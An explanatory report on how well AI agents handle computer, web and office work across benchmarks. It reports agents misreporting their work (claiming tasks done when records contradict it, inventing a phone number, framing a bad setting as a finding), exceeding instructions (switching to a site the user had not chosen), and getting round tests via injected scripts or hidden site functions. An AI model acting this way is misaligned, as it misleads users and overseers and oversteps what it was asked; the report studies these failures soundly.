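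Some steps also matter more than others. If an agent clicks on the wrong tab, it can click again. But if it misreads the rule for daily allowances, every later step that uses the rule may be wrong, even if the agent carries it out perfectly. A single mistake can therefore make the agent fail several checkpoints, though many mistakes don't make it fail any.

Opus 4.8 finishes one task in five. If it had an independent 54.8% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would finish about one in ten million. Its successes and failures must therefore cluster by task, so it completes some tasks and misses a large part of others.

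Grouping tasks by length gives a similar result. GPT-5.5 finished 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes. If its risk of failure per minute were constant, it would finish at most about 6% (0.24²) of tasks at least twice as long, or one or two of the 24 tasks between 90 and 137 minutes. It finished four. With so few tasks, luck could explain some of the difference, but Opus 4.7 shows the same pattern.

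Compounding errors still matter, because a longer task usually has more steps that can go wrong. But they can't explain why GPT-5.5 fails three quarters of the tasks under 45 minutes. Those failures depend on what the tasks require.

### What agents lose track of

XLANG Lab labeled every task with one or more of ten kinds of difficulty. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that agents are weakest on four of them, all of which involve finding or keeping information that the instructions don't give directly.

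**Hidden information** affects 43 tasks. In the expense claim, for example, the user only hints at where the employee number is by mentioning an earlier report, and the agent has to realize that it can get personal details from an old form.

Another 43 tasks involve **many items to track**, and an agent can understand a rule but apply it to only some of the items. In one task, the agent has to collect the CVs of a group of job applicants. MiniMax M3 worked out who the applicants were but delivered only one of the expected files. It missed CVs that had arrived by email and others that were behind passwords or links.

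**Conflicting sources** appear in 39 tasks and **changes during the task** in 10. One purchase-order task has both. The agent plays an accountant who must approve or reject requests under rules a manager posted in a team chat. While the agent is reading the requests, the manager grants an exception for a camera. Later, the manager raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different approved supplier. Some earlier decisions that were right are now wrong, and the agent has to find and change them.

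GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both failed this task. GPT-5.5 edited the data inside the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a late approval for a Salesforce software purchase. XLANG Lab attributes these failures to agents largely ignoring messages once they have a plan and putting little effort into rechecking earlier work.

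Forgetting makes these problems worse. Agents often keep what they have learned only in their reasoning, which they may compress as a task goes on, so an exact amount or rule may be lost by the time an agent fills in a form. OpenAI describes a partial remedy for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, its agent software. Earlier models summarized their work whenever the context window filled up, and each summary could lose details. Astra can keep separate notes and search its earlier context. OpenAI also says that Astra can take in new requirements without losing the original request, but gives no separate score for tasks that change midway.

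XLANG Lab chose these four difficulties based on its reading of the trajectories, and the scores give the choice less support. GPT-5.5 completed 20.5% of the tasks with conflicting sources and three of the ten that changed midway, both above its overall rate of 13.0%. Visual work looks like a bigger weakness for Opus 4.7, which had a partial score of about 44% on tasks that required precise visual placement or editing images, video or sound, compared with 50.4% on tasks with hidden information and 52.5% on those with many items.

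The scores are also an imperfect measure of how agents handle each difficulty, because most tasks combine several, and an agent may fail before it reaches the one being tested or find a way around it. GPT-5.5 passed a task based on Chrome's dinosaur game, meant to test reactions to a moving screen, by inserting a script that read the picture and controlled the game. XLANG Lab therefore checked the records of three models to see whether each difficulty had actually stopped them. This identifies causes better than the scores do, but it depends on judgment. The four difficulties are well-documented ways for agents to fail, but it is uncertain whether they are the most important ones.

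Agents sometimes handle missing information well. In one visa application task, the user's bank certificate showed $12,000, but the program cost $18,000. Weaker agents submitted incomplete applications. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked the user for a new certificate and submitted the application with the corrected one.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that success on software tasks depended mainly on task length. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that this pattern holds only partly for computer use.

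XLANG Lab compared the estimated time a person needs for each task with the average partial score of five models. The models usually did poorly on long tasks, averaging below 0.3 on 76.3% of those that take a person more than two hours. They also struggled with many short tasks, averaging below 0.3 on 44.4% of those that take a person less than 30 minutes and above 0.7 on only 11.1%. The percentages for short tasks are consistent with a group of only nine, which is too few for the exact shares to mean much.

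Some short tasks are hard because they need quick reactions or good eyesight. In a hotel-booking task, the user has to close an advertisement that keeps moving around the screen. People do this without thinking, but by the time an agent has taken a screenshot, located the close button and clicked, the button has moved. XLANG Lab considers this a structural limit of agents that work from screenshots, though Opus 4.7 got past the advertisement in one attempt. GPT-5.5 reached the checkout page by calling the website's hidden functions.

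In June 2026, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed around 80% of the original OSWorld tasks, which take a median of two minutes, and 20% to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take under 45 minutes. Their time horizon for computer use, the task length at which they would succeed half the time, was therefore probably between a few minutes and 45 minutes. The range is wide because the two sets of tasks differ in more than length.

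Steel.dev's list doesn't break down the newer scores by task length. GPT-5.5's completion rate on the shortest tasks, those under 45 minutes, was nearly twice its overall rate. If the same ratio held, a model that completes 32% of all 108 tasks would finish more than half of the shortest ones, but it could still fail most of those that take a person an afternoon.

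## How do agents perform on live websites?

On live websites, agents are good at looking things up but much worse at tasks that end in an order, a booking or an application. In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44 of 45 easy browsing tasks on public sites. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 25% and 45% of everyday tasks that end in a submission, depending on how strict the judge was. Some of these failures happen because websites block automated visitors. Researchers have sorted only one set of failed runs by cause, and blocking affected about a third of them, or up to half if login problems are included.

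### What changes when the site is real

The copied websites in OSWorld 2.0 look the same to every agent, but a real shop may move its checkout button, show different visitors different pages, or sell out of the product. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 set of web tasks, and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions.

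Many sites also try to keep programs out. A CAPTCHA tests whether a visitor is a person, for example by making them hold down a button. Some versions run invisibly and reject any browser that looks automated. Logins can also block an agent. In the invoice job, the finance form might log the agent out after the tenth invoice and send a new code to an employee's phone.

A wrong click on a real shopping site, unlike one on a copy, may also buy something. Researchers who test on live sites therefore either choose tasks that only involve reading or block the last step of the task.

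### Claimed and measured success

In early 2025, developers reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 live websites. Xue and colleagues doubted these figures and built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 sites. At least two people graded each attempt. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents each completed about 30%.

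The older WebVoyager tasks were too easy. A simple program that typed a query into Google and opened one of the results solved 51% of a WebVoyager sample, but only 22% of a sample from the new set. WebVoyager's automatic judge also used the agents' final answers, which sometimes described things that hadn't happened. A wrong or missing filter or sort order, such as the wrong price range, caused 57.7% of Operator's failures on the new tasks.

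Reported scores have since risen above 90%. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* ranking, last updated in April 2026, lists 97.0% for Browser Use Cloud and 93.0% for GPT-5.4. It's hard to tell how much of this rise is real, because the developers reported these scores themselves and used different automatic judges. The best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran the agents independently, was 42.3%, for GPT-5 in a simple harness.

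Agents have probably improved a lot on these tasks, but Xue and colleagues left out websites with strong bot protection. Even if a 97% success rate were reliable, it would apply only to sites that agents can access.

### Long tasks across several sites

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer browsing tasks. The researchers recruited 248 people in the US and UK to label their own browsing histories, then used a language model to combine related errands into longer ones. They added tasks they wrote and others a model generated, for a total of 200. In one task, the agent has to find ten knee surgeons in New York whose official profiles mention a certain operation, list them in a spreadsheet, leave each profile open in a tab, and summarize which hospitals appear most often. GPT-5.4 did all of this in 93 steps.

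The checker is a language model that sees every screenshot and judges about six requirements per task, one at a time. In a sample of 120 attempts, it agreed with people 92.6% of the time on whether the whole task was complete. A judge that gave a single verdict on the whole attempt agreed with them 75.2% of the time. Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks according to the checker and 37.0% according to the single-verdict judge.

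| Model | Easy (45 tasks) | Medium (46) | Hard (109) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% | 1.8% | 31.0% |

All three groups of tasks use live sites, so the live web alone can't explain the drop from 97.8% to 11.0%. Harder tasks have more parts and involve more sites. Agents also run into the 100-step limit on them. Opus 4.6 reached that limit on 39% of tasks, and it completed many more tasks when Jang and colleagues allowed 200 steps.

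Some failures came from how agents divided their effort. In six of the 12 attempts where Opus 4.6 scored zero, it kept researching and never produced the document the user wanted. On broad tasks, such as planning a trip to all 30 major league baseball stadiums, both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 often got stuck on the first stage, like collecting schedules. Agents have similar trouble with many items in OSWorld 2.0.

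When a site refused access, Opus 4.6 sometimes read an archived copy from the Wayback Machine instead. A recent enough copy can work for checking a class timetable, but not for booking a class.

### Everyday tasks that end in a submission

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering food, applying for a flat and creating a meeting poll, across 144 live sites. Before the test, a person completes each task and identifies the browser message that would place the order or send the form. During the test, the agent works on the real site up to that point, when a browser extension blocks the message and saves its contents.

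In one task, the agent orders one Pad Thai on Uber Eats with the note "no peanuts". It gets a fictional customer's name and address and a temporary email account, and has 30 minutes to finish. A language model compares the agent's attempt with a person's attempt at the same task and checks that the agent reached the final step with the right dish, quantity, address and note.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate of the eight models, at 33.3%. Of the 153 tasks, 68 were not completed by any model. A person took a median of about four and a half minutes per task, and Sonnet 4.6 took about ten. The automated judge agreed with human graders on 93% of Sonnet 4.6's attempts and 85% of GPT-5.4's.

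The results depend on the judge more than the blocking method suggests. The eight models passed about 215 attempts, but only 111 attempts triggered the block, so roughly half of the passes or more depend on how the judge interpreted what happened earlier in the attempt. The rules allow an attempt to pass without triggering the block if the agent does everything it can and then needs something it doesn't have, such as a valid payment card.

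The harness made an even bigger difference. Ecosyste.ms' *ClawBench*, a copy of the project's own page from June 2026, gives scores for the same tasks in another harness, called Hermes:

| Model | OpenClaw harness | Hermes harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 25.5% |

The widely quoted 33.3% is therefore a poor estimate of what Sonnet 4.6 can do. GPT-5.4's score of 6.5% is even less informative, because the model often stopped after a few actions in OpenClaw without finishing the task.

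A second version of the benchmark has 130 tasks and two scores. NAIL Group's *ClawBench Leaderboard* defines "intercepted" as the share of attempts that reached the right final message, and "reward" as the share that also had the right contents in that message. Opus 4.7 reached the final message in 54.6% of tasks. It passed 44.6% of tasks when the judge accepted anything that didn't contradict the instructions, and 24.6% when the judge rejected ambiguous cases. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 45.4%, 35.4% and 18.5%. Given the gap between the lenient and strict scores, a user would want to check each order before it goes out.

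### How much of the difference comes from blocking?

Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed attempts in the OpenClaw harness and noted what went wrong. A few attempts had more than one problem.

| Problem | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The site blocked the agent as a bot | 8 |
| The agent stopped before submitting | 7 |
| The agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| The agent chose the wrong product or version | 4 |
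| The agent got stuck in a loop on a changing page | 3 |
| The agent made up information for the form | 2 |

Sonnet 4.6 failed 102 tasks in all. If the sample is typical, bot checks affected about 31 of them. Excluding those would raise its score from 33% to about 42%, and excluding the login failures as well would raise it to at most about 50%. These figures are rough because the sample has only 26 attempts, and the true share of failures that involve bot checks could be anywhere from a sixth to a half.

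The effect of blocking is also hard to separate from an agent's ability, because advanced models can solve some CAPTCHAs and the browser setup affects how often they encounter one. Sonnet 4.6 completed 36 more tasks when switched to Hermes, about as many as it seems to have failed because of bot checks, though the scores don't show whether these were the same tasks.

An agent can also respond badly when a site blocks it. The Chinese model GLM-5 was asked to apply for a flat on Zillow, which blocked it with a press-and-hold test. GLM-5 recognized the test but couldn't get past it, so it moved to a different rental site, even though the user had asked for Zillow. It didn't apply for a flat on either site.

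Other failures have little to do with blocking. On the cosmetics site Soko Glam, Sonnet 4.6 put the right two products in the basket but stopped while typing the delivery address. On a charity's website, it passed the task but gave a phone number it had made up.

Everyday tasks are also hard without a live website. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 100 personal tasks in simulated workspaces, where agents use commands and don't encounter CAPTCHAs. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.5%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 61.9%. The marking is strict enough that 518 of 846 attempts at a task about choosing a restaurant failed only because they didn't name the required source files.

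Agents score lower on live sites when they have to submit something. Opus 4.7 completes around 80% of the original OSWorld tasks and at most 45% of the newer ClawBench tasks. But the tasks also differ, and none of these studies isolated the effect of the live site by running the same tasks on a website and on a copy of it.

The published ClawBench scores also include no models newer than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model finished Mind2Web browser tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol, but gave no success rate. The newest models would probably complete more ClawBench tasks, though site owners who want to keep programs out may still block them.

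### Finding information and using it

Many browsing tasks end in a document rather than a purchase. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) gave agents 110 tasks that involve searching the live web and then building a document, spreadsheet or slide deck in Google's office programs. They estimate that a typical task would take a person more than two hours.

One task is to make a presentation on the history of video games for 12-year-olds. The agent has to find a reliable source for each of five sections and write a slide from it, with a citation at the lower left and a credited picture on the right. A program checks the colors, positions and order of the slides. A language model judges, for example, whether a picture suits the topic. Each task has about 25 checks.

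The best agent was Perplexity's Comet browser, running Claude Opus 4.7. It earned 70.0% partial credit but fully completed only three of the 110 tasks (2.7%), all of them text documents. One of its slide decks passed more than half of its checks but was too messy to use.

Gill and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that agents can often find the right information but fail to turn it into a usable product. Comet passed about two thirds of the checks on retrieved information and a similar share, 65%, of those on position and layout. The retrieval checks also compare values in the agent's work with reference answers, so a figure that the agent found but never put on a slide can count as missing. A clearer test would give agents the facts and have them build the same slides.

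The 2.7% may also be slightly too low. In a sample of 100 checks, the automatic verdict matched an expert's 82% of the time, and one wrong verdict out of 25 is enough to fail a good document. The researchers' own finished versions passed every check, so the tasks are possible.

Newer models make short edits to Office files almost without error, so the main difficulty is probably choosing the material and arranging dozens of details without getting any wrong.

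### Live sites or copies?

Live sites are more realistic than saved pages because they have pop-ups, logins and a huge choice of sources. Gill and colleagues used them because a saved set of pages would make the search too easy. But tests on live sites still leave out much of the real web. Jang and colleagues removed browsing tasks that needed a login, and ClawBench excludes tasks that require a code sent to a phone or an identity check. ClawBench's agents also start with a new browser profile, and they might have less trouble in someone's own browser, already logged in and with a saved card.

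Tests on copies of websites are easier to repeat than tests on live ones. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) describes REAL, a benchmark built from copies that behave the same way each time. ClawBench's developers report that two runs of the same model gave scores within two points of each other, but this doesn't make a model tested in May comparable with one tested in December, after the sites have changed. ClawBench keeps video, screenshots and network traffic from each attempt, so other researchers can check how an old attempt was judged even when they can't repeat the test.

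Copies of websites are also safer, and they let an agent complete tasks that involve paying, cancelling or deleting. The checker can then look at the result in the database. Blocking the final message on a live site works well for the tasks ClawBench includes. Among 177,687 other messages that could have changed something on a site, Zhang and colleagues found 464 that looked like submissions, and none completed an order or did anything else irreversible. But the researchers had already excluded tasks that a single block couldn't make safe, such as those with several irreversible steps.

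OpenAI measures harmful mistakes separately, using computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior. GPT-6 Astra had a failure rate of 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate fell to 1.8% with automatic review of its actions switched on.

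## Does the work meet an employer's standard?

Besides completing assigned tasks, an employee in an accounts department, for example, has to decide which request is urgent, follow the company's rules, wait for colleagues, and raise problems that nobody asked about. The best agent now completes about 70% of simulated working days without missing a duty or breaking a rule. No model has met the standard that applies to employees on real work from one research organization.

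### A simulated working day

Wong (2026), in *ORGWorld*, tested 18 models on one nine-hour workday in each of 56 simulated companies. Each company has nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The handbook has 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

The agent handles routine requests under the company's procedures while working on a project that involves several departments. The agent needs colleagues to do some parts of the project, so it has to ask the right person, get on with other work, and come back when the answer arrives. New events during the day may change what is most urgent. The agent also has to infer some of its duties, because it isn't given a full list.

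A day counts as solved only if the agent completes every required responsibility and takes no prohibited action. Programs check the business outcomes, the prohibited actions and the timing. Wong also used expert reviewers and checked that each day had a solution.

Suppose the invoice job took place on such a day, and the handbook required a manager to approve the first payment to any new supplier. An agent that entered all 20 invoices correctly but submitted one without approval would fail the whole day. So would an agent that asked for approval but then did not submit the invoice before the deadline.

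Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%). Thirteen of the 18 models solved less than 20%, or at most 11 days each. With only 56 days, Fable 5.2's score has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so luck could explain part of its lead over Gemini but not its lead over the bottom 13.

Small error rates add up here, as on other tests with all-or-nothing scoring. An agent that got each of ten independent duties right 85% of the time would get all ten right on only about a fifth of days, so the weaker models may do most of each day's work correctly.

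The strict rule is still reasonable for an employer. If the chance of success were the same every day, an agent with Fable 5.2's score would have no failed days in about 16% of five-day weeks. How much a failed day matters depends on what went wrong. A late reply to a colleague and a forbidden payment both fail the day, but an employer would forgive the late reply much sooner.

An agent can solve most nine-hour days even though the best completion rates on the much shorter tasks of OSWorld 2.0 are below 50%. Much of a nine-hour day consists of separate requests rather than one long task, and an error in one doesn't necessarily affect the next. Some of the time presumably passes while colleagues do their part. The results also come from different models, and nobody has published an OSWorld 2.0 completion rate for Fable 5.2 to compare with its ORGWorld score.

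The colleagues are the least realistic part of the test. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which compares benchmarks that use simulated people, notes that ORGWorld's colleagues follow prewritten scripts. This makes comparisons between models fairer, because every agent meets the same colleagues. But a real colleague might misunderstand a request, promise an answer and forget it, or agree to something they have no authority to approve, and a script includes such behavior only if its author thought of it.

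### Real tasks from a research organization

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026, the senior researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over several tasks to AI. Ho counted a task as completed only if he would want to use the result in practice. One routine online task was moving an article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and to Epoch's website. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, moved part of the article to Substack but got the footnotes badly wrong. Ho gave AI a 10% chance of doing the whole job, even slowly, by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

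The AI systems failed all of Ho's tasks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October, Epoch followed up with a larger set, the Epoch Automation Reports (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

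Epoch's staff graded the results by hand, using a rubric, or list of criteria, for each task. They used the criteria they would apply to an employee's work, and meeting all of them would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it.

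One of the original tasks was to make a basic chart. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch removed the task from the test and now partly automates this step in its daily work. Keeping the task, with full marks, would have raised the average by only about three points. Removing tasks that models pass could matter more in later rounds, though, because the average would then cover increasingly hard tasks.

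Another task, which GPT-6 Astra failed, was to run a pilot experiment (a small trial before a full study) on several AI models. Astra set the models' token limit too low, so in 22% of the runs the model under test couldn't return an answer. Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. That conclusion would be wrong even if the code ran perfectly and the report was well written, because the failures only showed that the experiment had a faulty setting.

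The models also struggled with graphic design. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style, but it put so much information into one graph that the point was hard to see. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple, clean chart. The model can make an acceptable basic chart, but it was much worse at deciding what to leave out.

The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on work that required judgment, such as designing an informative experiment. The open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

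On November 17, Epoch published a second round of tests with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general AI ability.

This is strong evidence about Epoch's work but much weaker evidence about other employers' work. There were only eleven tasks, and the people who set the standard also graded the work. Planning research and designing explanatory graphics also have little in common with entering invoices. The test is harsh in one respect, because the models had a single attempt, while a new employee would probably get comments on a first draft and a chance to fix it. An employer willing to comment on drafts might get acceptable work from models that failed here.

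### How much depends on the choice of work

Agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index are among the lowest on any test of paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI gave agents real projects from online freelance platforms. When the index launched in late 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, according to Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* (2025). By mid-2026, the best was still below 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. Both figures predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which would probably do better.

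By then, agents were completing more than 80% of the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified. The difference comes largely from the tasks in each test. The index uses whole projects, many of them creative, and an agent succeeds only if the finished product is of professional quality. A company might hire a freelancer to make a product video but would seldom hire one to enter 20 invoices, so the index is good evidence about whether agents can replace freelancers on such platforms but poor evidence about routine office work.

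According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, the index has 240 projects in 23 fields, so 2.5% is six projects. The commenter attributes 45.6% of failures to work below a professional standard and 35.7% to incomplete or malformed deliverables. If these figures are right, poor quality was more common than unfinished work.

OpenAI's GDPval uses smaller pieces of work from ordinary occupations. In one example given by Epoch AI, the agent is an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and must prepare a quote for a possible customer. It gets the customer's request and a price spreadsheet, and must look up the relevant World Health Organization standards and deliver an Excel file. In another, it answers an inquiry about a US government retirement plan by email. These tasks come with most of their materials and specify the form of the answer, so they are much closer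 to the invoice job than a video is.

GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is at the other extreme. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at the launch on November 1, at 12%. Later that month, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. These models lose some points because safety filters sometimes stop them from attempting tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment.

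GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 64.5% on Agents' Last Exam, a broader test from researchers at Berkeley, which is more than three times its score on GDPx. Kan and colleagues criticize Agents' Last Exam and GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy or by O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. They argue that a test of the strongest models should cover the fields where customers have most reason to pay for them. That makes sense for ranking new models. But SemiAnalysis deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate, so a low GDPx score is weak evidence of how well a model does ordinary administrative work.

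### Why the same models score 98% on office edits

Four differences could explain why models that score 98% on short edits in Excel, Word and PowerPoint do so much worse on these tests. The agent may have to find the information it needs, work to a standard that nobody has written down, produce something longer, or get everything right to earn any credit. The tests combine these in different ways:

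| Test | Information the agent starts with | Standard | Scoring | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short office edits | The right files | A fixed result | Partial | 98% |
| ORGWorld | A handbook, business systems and colleagues | Duties and rules | All or nothing | 69.6% |
| SWE-CoWork | A brief handoff, records and colleagues | Private tests of the software | All or nothing | Under 8% |
| Epoch Automation Reports | About what a new employee gets | Epoch's judgment of staff work | Partial | 65% |

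Agents can score much higher when partial work counts than when only completed tasks do. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gave agents 101 software assignments in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. Each assignment starts with a short handoff, and the agent has to gather the remaining requirements from colleagues and workplace records, which may contradict each other. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests that the new code was meant to satisfy, but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 5 at its highest setting also has a higher partial score (77.67%) than completion rate (44.33%).

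But Epoch's 65% and the 98% on office edits are both partial scores, so strict scoring can't explain the gap between them. Most of it must come from differences in the work itself.

**Missing information** accounts for some of it. People who build benchmark tasks usually choose the files the agent will need, which does part of the job for it. *WorkWorlds* (2026) measured the effect by rebuilding a pharmaceutical company, PharmaCo, from historical data donated by a real company. Two experts then selected the files for each task, as current benchmarks do. Agents met 76.7% of the criteria when given the experts' selections and 68.0% when given everything the employee in that role could see.

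The agents presumably did worse because they had to pick out the relevant files themselves. Switching from one expert's selection to the other's mattered almost as much, changing the pass rate for the same task by an average of 6.6 points. A small difference in scores between two office benchmarks may therefore only mean that one team provided a more helpful selection of files.

In SWE-CoWork, agents have to get missing information from colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it didn't ask again when a colleague put off answering.

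Xuan also tested giving agents the complete requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra and the model Seed Evolving passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests, so missing information had caused many individual errors, but their completion rates didn't change. One failed test can make an assignment incomplete in this software work, so better information might help more in an office job with fewer requirements.

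**Unstated standards** are harder to measure. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, includes a client named Anna who moved out of her apartment in August 2024 and wants to sell it. She asks whether closing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. Under US rules, a seller can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if she has lived in the home for at least two of the previous five years. The agent correctly answered that Anna would qualify on either date.

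The agent didn't mention that Anna would stop qualifying for the exclusion around the end of August 2027. She hadn't asked, but a good tax adviser would have warned her that she could lose it if the sale was delayed. A checker that looked only for the answer to Anna's question would pass the agent, but an employer might not. Surge AI sells data and training for AI models, so it has a commercial interest in finding such gaps, but this one is easy to recognize.

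Companies could write down some of these standards, such as "Always tell the client when a tax benefit expires." It's much harder to write a rule for how much information is too much for a particular chart, and Fable 5.1 got this wrong even with plenty of examples. This may partly explain why the newest models do fairly well in ORGWorld, where duties and rules are definite enough for a program to check, but still fall short on Epoch's test. This is a guess, because the two tests differ in many other ways.

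**Longer deliverables** leave more room for mistakes, even in familiar software. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* tests models on long office tasks, using automated checks to grade the results against detailed criteria. All the models were much faster and cheaper than people doing the same tasks, but none came close to the quality of the people's work. Because the software is familiar, this suggests that the difficulty lies in the work itself. For example, an agent that reliably enters totals in a spreadsheet may still build a poor budget.

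### When is unfinished work worth having?

Defenders of agents can reply that work doesn't have to be perfect to save time. If an agent produces most of a report in ten minutes, an employee can fix the rest. Hong and colleagues accept that such drafts can be useful, but point out that a person still has to check them and correct each mistake.

Simple arithmetic shows when this is worthwhile. Let *T* be the time a person needs to do the job alone, *R* the time to review the agent's work, *F* the time to fix it when it isn't acceptable, and *p* the chance that it is acceptable as it stands. Using the agent saves time on average if

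R + (1 − p) × F < T

Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours to write. The agent's draft is never acceptable, so *p* is zero, but it takes two hours to review and four to fix. Using the agent saves the employee four hours despite its 0% completion rate. If the draft took nine hours to fix, using the agent would waste an hour. A completion rate alone can't distinguish these cases, and neither can a partial score, because the criteria the agent misses may be the ones that take longest to fix.

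Epoch's failed tasks probably differ in how much work the agent's draft would save. A designer could perhaps fix a cluttered graph by deleting half of it. The pilot experiment with the wrong token limit would need new runs and a new analysis, so the draft would save very little work.

If the person has to throw away bad work and start again, *F* equals *T*, and the condition becomes *R* < *p* × *T*. With a 70% chance of success, the agent saves time if the review takes less than 70% of the time needed to do the job. With a 5% chance, the review of a 20-hour project has to take less than an hour. An agent with a score like the one on the Remote Labor Index would therefore be nearly useless for whole projects, unless the person can reuse parts of its work.

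The calculation assumes that the reviewer finds every error, which may become harder as agents improve. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch and described the results in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He asked it for something impressive to share with readers, and from that single request it made a video he judged to be at the level of a human expert. The model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but Mollick finds these gaps harder to describe because they no longer consist of simple errors or made-up facts. A reviewer needs more time to notice that a polished analysis has answered a slightly different question than to spot a made-up source.

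Epoch's charts are an example of agents saving effort in actual use. The basic chart task has a definite result, a person can judge it at a glance, and Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, so in the formula *p* is high and *R* is tiny. But this is one step at one organization, and comparing the hours people spend with and without an agent would be better evidence. Mollick also points out that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many, so even an agent that did all the computer work would leave much of the job undone.

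The argument about drafts also applies only to work that someone can review before it takes effect, such as a report that an employee can correct before sending it to a client. In ORGWorld, as in many office jobs, the agent acts during the day, so a prohibited action has already happened by the time anyone reviews it. An employer could require approval before each payment or message, but then an employee would have to be available all day, and the time spent on approvals would count toward *R*.

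## Do agents notice their own mistakes?

Agents miss many of their own mistakes and usually report the faulty work as finished. In the browser test of Excel, Word and PowerPoint tasks, Artificial Analysis counted 400 finished attempts that lost points. In 349 of them, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitations.

An error does much less harm if the agent points it out. Suppose two agents each enter 100 invoices and get five wrong. The first lists ten invoices it is unsure about, including all five errors, so an employee can find them all by checking those ten. The second says it entered all 100 correctly, so the employee has to check every invoice to find the errors. Many people would believe the report and check nothing, and the wrong payments would go out unnoticed until a supplier complained.

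### False reports of success

In that test, agents reported 87% of their faulty attempts as done, but they may not have known about the errors. An agent that has misread $2,300 as $2,800 has no reason to mention a problem. The 87% is a share of faulty attempts only, and the best models lost few points, so it doesn't show how often agents make mistakes.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the system's records contradict it. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contains no such change. Advani examined public test runs of eight models in simulated customer service. False successes made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks. There were about 600 of them and 4,538 real successes, so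 if the agents also claimed success every time they succeeded, about one claim in nine was false.

In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, false successes made up only 3% of failures. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check them, but this was the only set of tasks that allowed such a check.

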